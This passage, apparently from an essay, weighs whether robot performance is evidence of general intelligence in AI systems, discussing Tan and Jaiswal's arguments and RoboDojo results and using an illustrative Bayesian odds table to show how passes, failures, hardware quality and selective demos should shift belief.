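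One objection to these arguments is that robots succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and much of the evidence supports it. Walking policies cope with rubble because engineers varied the terrain in simulation, and Amazon's Vulcan fills shelves with a gripper and a plank designed for that one job, so neither system is general. Failures can also come from poor sensing, since a robot that can't feel a plug against a socket is at a disadvantage whatever is controlling it.

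Tan and Jaiswal consider a version of this objection that assigns learning, planning and reasoning to general intelligence, and navigation, obstacle avoidance and motor control to robotics. They reply that the same argument could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Early AI researchers tried roughly that, and found that their abstractions left out most of what made the problems hard.

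The reply is convincing about planning. When Astra opened a drawer that then blocked its way to a bowl, it had reasoned badly about space and consequences, and a better gripper would not have prevented the mistake. The reply is less convincing about fingertip pressure. Most tasks involve both intelligence and robotics, so whether a failure matters to the argument about general intelligence depends on which part went wrong.

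Results from general-purpose models also count against the objection. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used the same harness on RoboDojo and differed about 25-fold in success. If robotics were a wholly separate problem, replacing one general model with another shouldn't make so much difference, unless OpenAI had trained the newer one on robots. But general ability doesn't fully explain robot performance, since Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-Max matched Astra on questions about spatial relations and did far worse at manipulation.

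Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, recognizing it will depend on what convinces people. AI performance in chess, exams and written tests of common sense has not convinced everyone, so they expect that most careful researchers will not accept that a system is AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions.

This is a prediction about opinion, and four academics have already declared in Nature that general intelligence has arrived, without waiting for a robot to demonstrate it. A long, uncontrolled trial isn't enough to establish general intelligence. Waymo's cars have driven among strangers for years, but hardly anyone calls them generally intelligent, because they only drive. Tan and Jaiswal also ask for a broad range of tasks, and that requirement matters more than the trial's length or uncontrolled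 setting.

### How much one test should change our minds

The disagreement between the sceptic and everyone else is partly about quantity, and a short calculation makes it easier to see. Suppose that we want to know whether a system is general or is a narrow system with very wide training. We write our belief as odds, so that even odds mean a 50 per cent chance of each. Bayes' rule says that, after a test,

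new odds = old odds × P(result | general) / P(result | narrow)

The fraction is the share of general systems that would produce the result, divided by the share of narrow systems that would. If the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and we learn nothing from the test about whether a system is general. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Invented test | General system passes (%) | Narrow system passes (%) | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by | Even odds become, after a pass or a failure |
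|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore, good hardware | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 60% or 20% |
| Same chore, poor hardware | 40 | 30 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 57% or 46% |
| Unfamiliar kind of task | 60 | 10 | 6 | 0.44 | 86% or 31% |

When a robot has good hardware, a failure is more informative than a success. A failure divides the odds that the system is general by four, while a success multiplies them by only 1.5, because a narrow system with enough practice often succeeds too. People who treat a robot's mistakes as damning are thinking of robots with good hardware.

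With poor hardware, the general system fails 60 per cent of the time and the narrow one 70 per cent. A failure is then very weak evidence about which system was in control, because both were likely to fail. Much of the disagreement over robot failures is about which of these two rows describes today's robots. People should give the failures much weight only if they think present arms, cameras and response times are good enough.

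Poor hardware weakens the evidence from a success less than the evidence from a failure. Suppose the equipment breaks down at random in half of all trials, whatever is controlling it. The pass rates in the top row fall from 90 and 60 per cent to 45 and 30 per cent. A pass still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but a failure now multiplies them by 0.79 instead of 0.25.

Unfamiliar tasks are the most useful for detecting generality because a narrow system would rarely succeed at them. Many impressive demonstrations are weak evidence of generality because a narrow system could have produced them. Figure's robots made beds in new homes, but Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, as one would to build a narrow system. We already know that a narrow policy can walk over rubble, so another robot that does it adds almost no evidence of generality.

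Repeating a test adds little evidence of general intelligence, because a narrow system that has learned to fold one towel will probably fold the next nine. Ten passes would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, only if they were independent. Testing the robot on ten different chores would be much more informative.

Selection can remove the evidential value of a success. If a company films ten independent attempts and publishes the best, a general system will almost always succeed at least once. So will a narrow system that fails 40% of the time, since it would fail all ten attempts in only about one set in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). The published success should therefore leave the odds that the system is general essentially unchanged.

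Arguments from robot performance to general intelligence often don't report how well a narrow system would have done on the same task. Astra's partial success with reversed coordinates seems like something a narrow policy couldn't manage, but without a trained policy's result under the same change, nobody can calculate how strongly that success supports a claim of general intelligence. Testing a trained policy this way would require few resources.

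People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree widely about whether a system is general, because they start with different estimates of how likely that is. After the system passes the unfamiliar task, someone who started at 1 per cent should rise to about 6 per cent, while someone who started at 50 per cent should rise to 86 per cent.

All of these odds are about the system in the test. People who cite robots usually want to know when general intelligence will arrive, which depends on how much likelier this year's results would be if it were close than if it were far off. Language models' failure to load a dishwasher in October 2026 is weak evidence either way. Their scores on other robot tasks were doubling in under two months, so we would expect them to fail that autumn even if success was only a year away.
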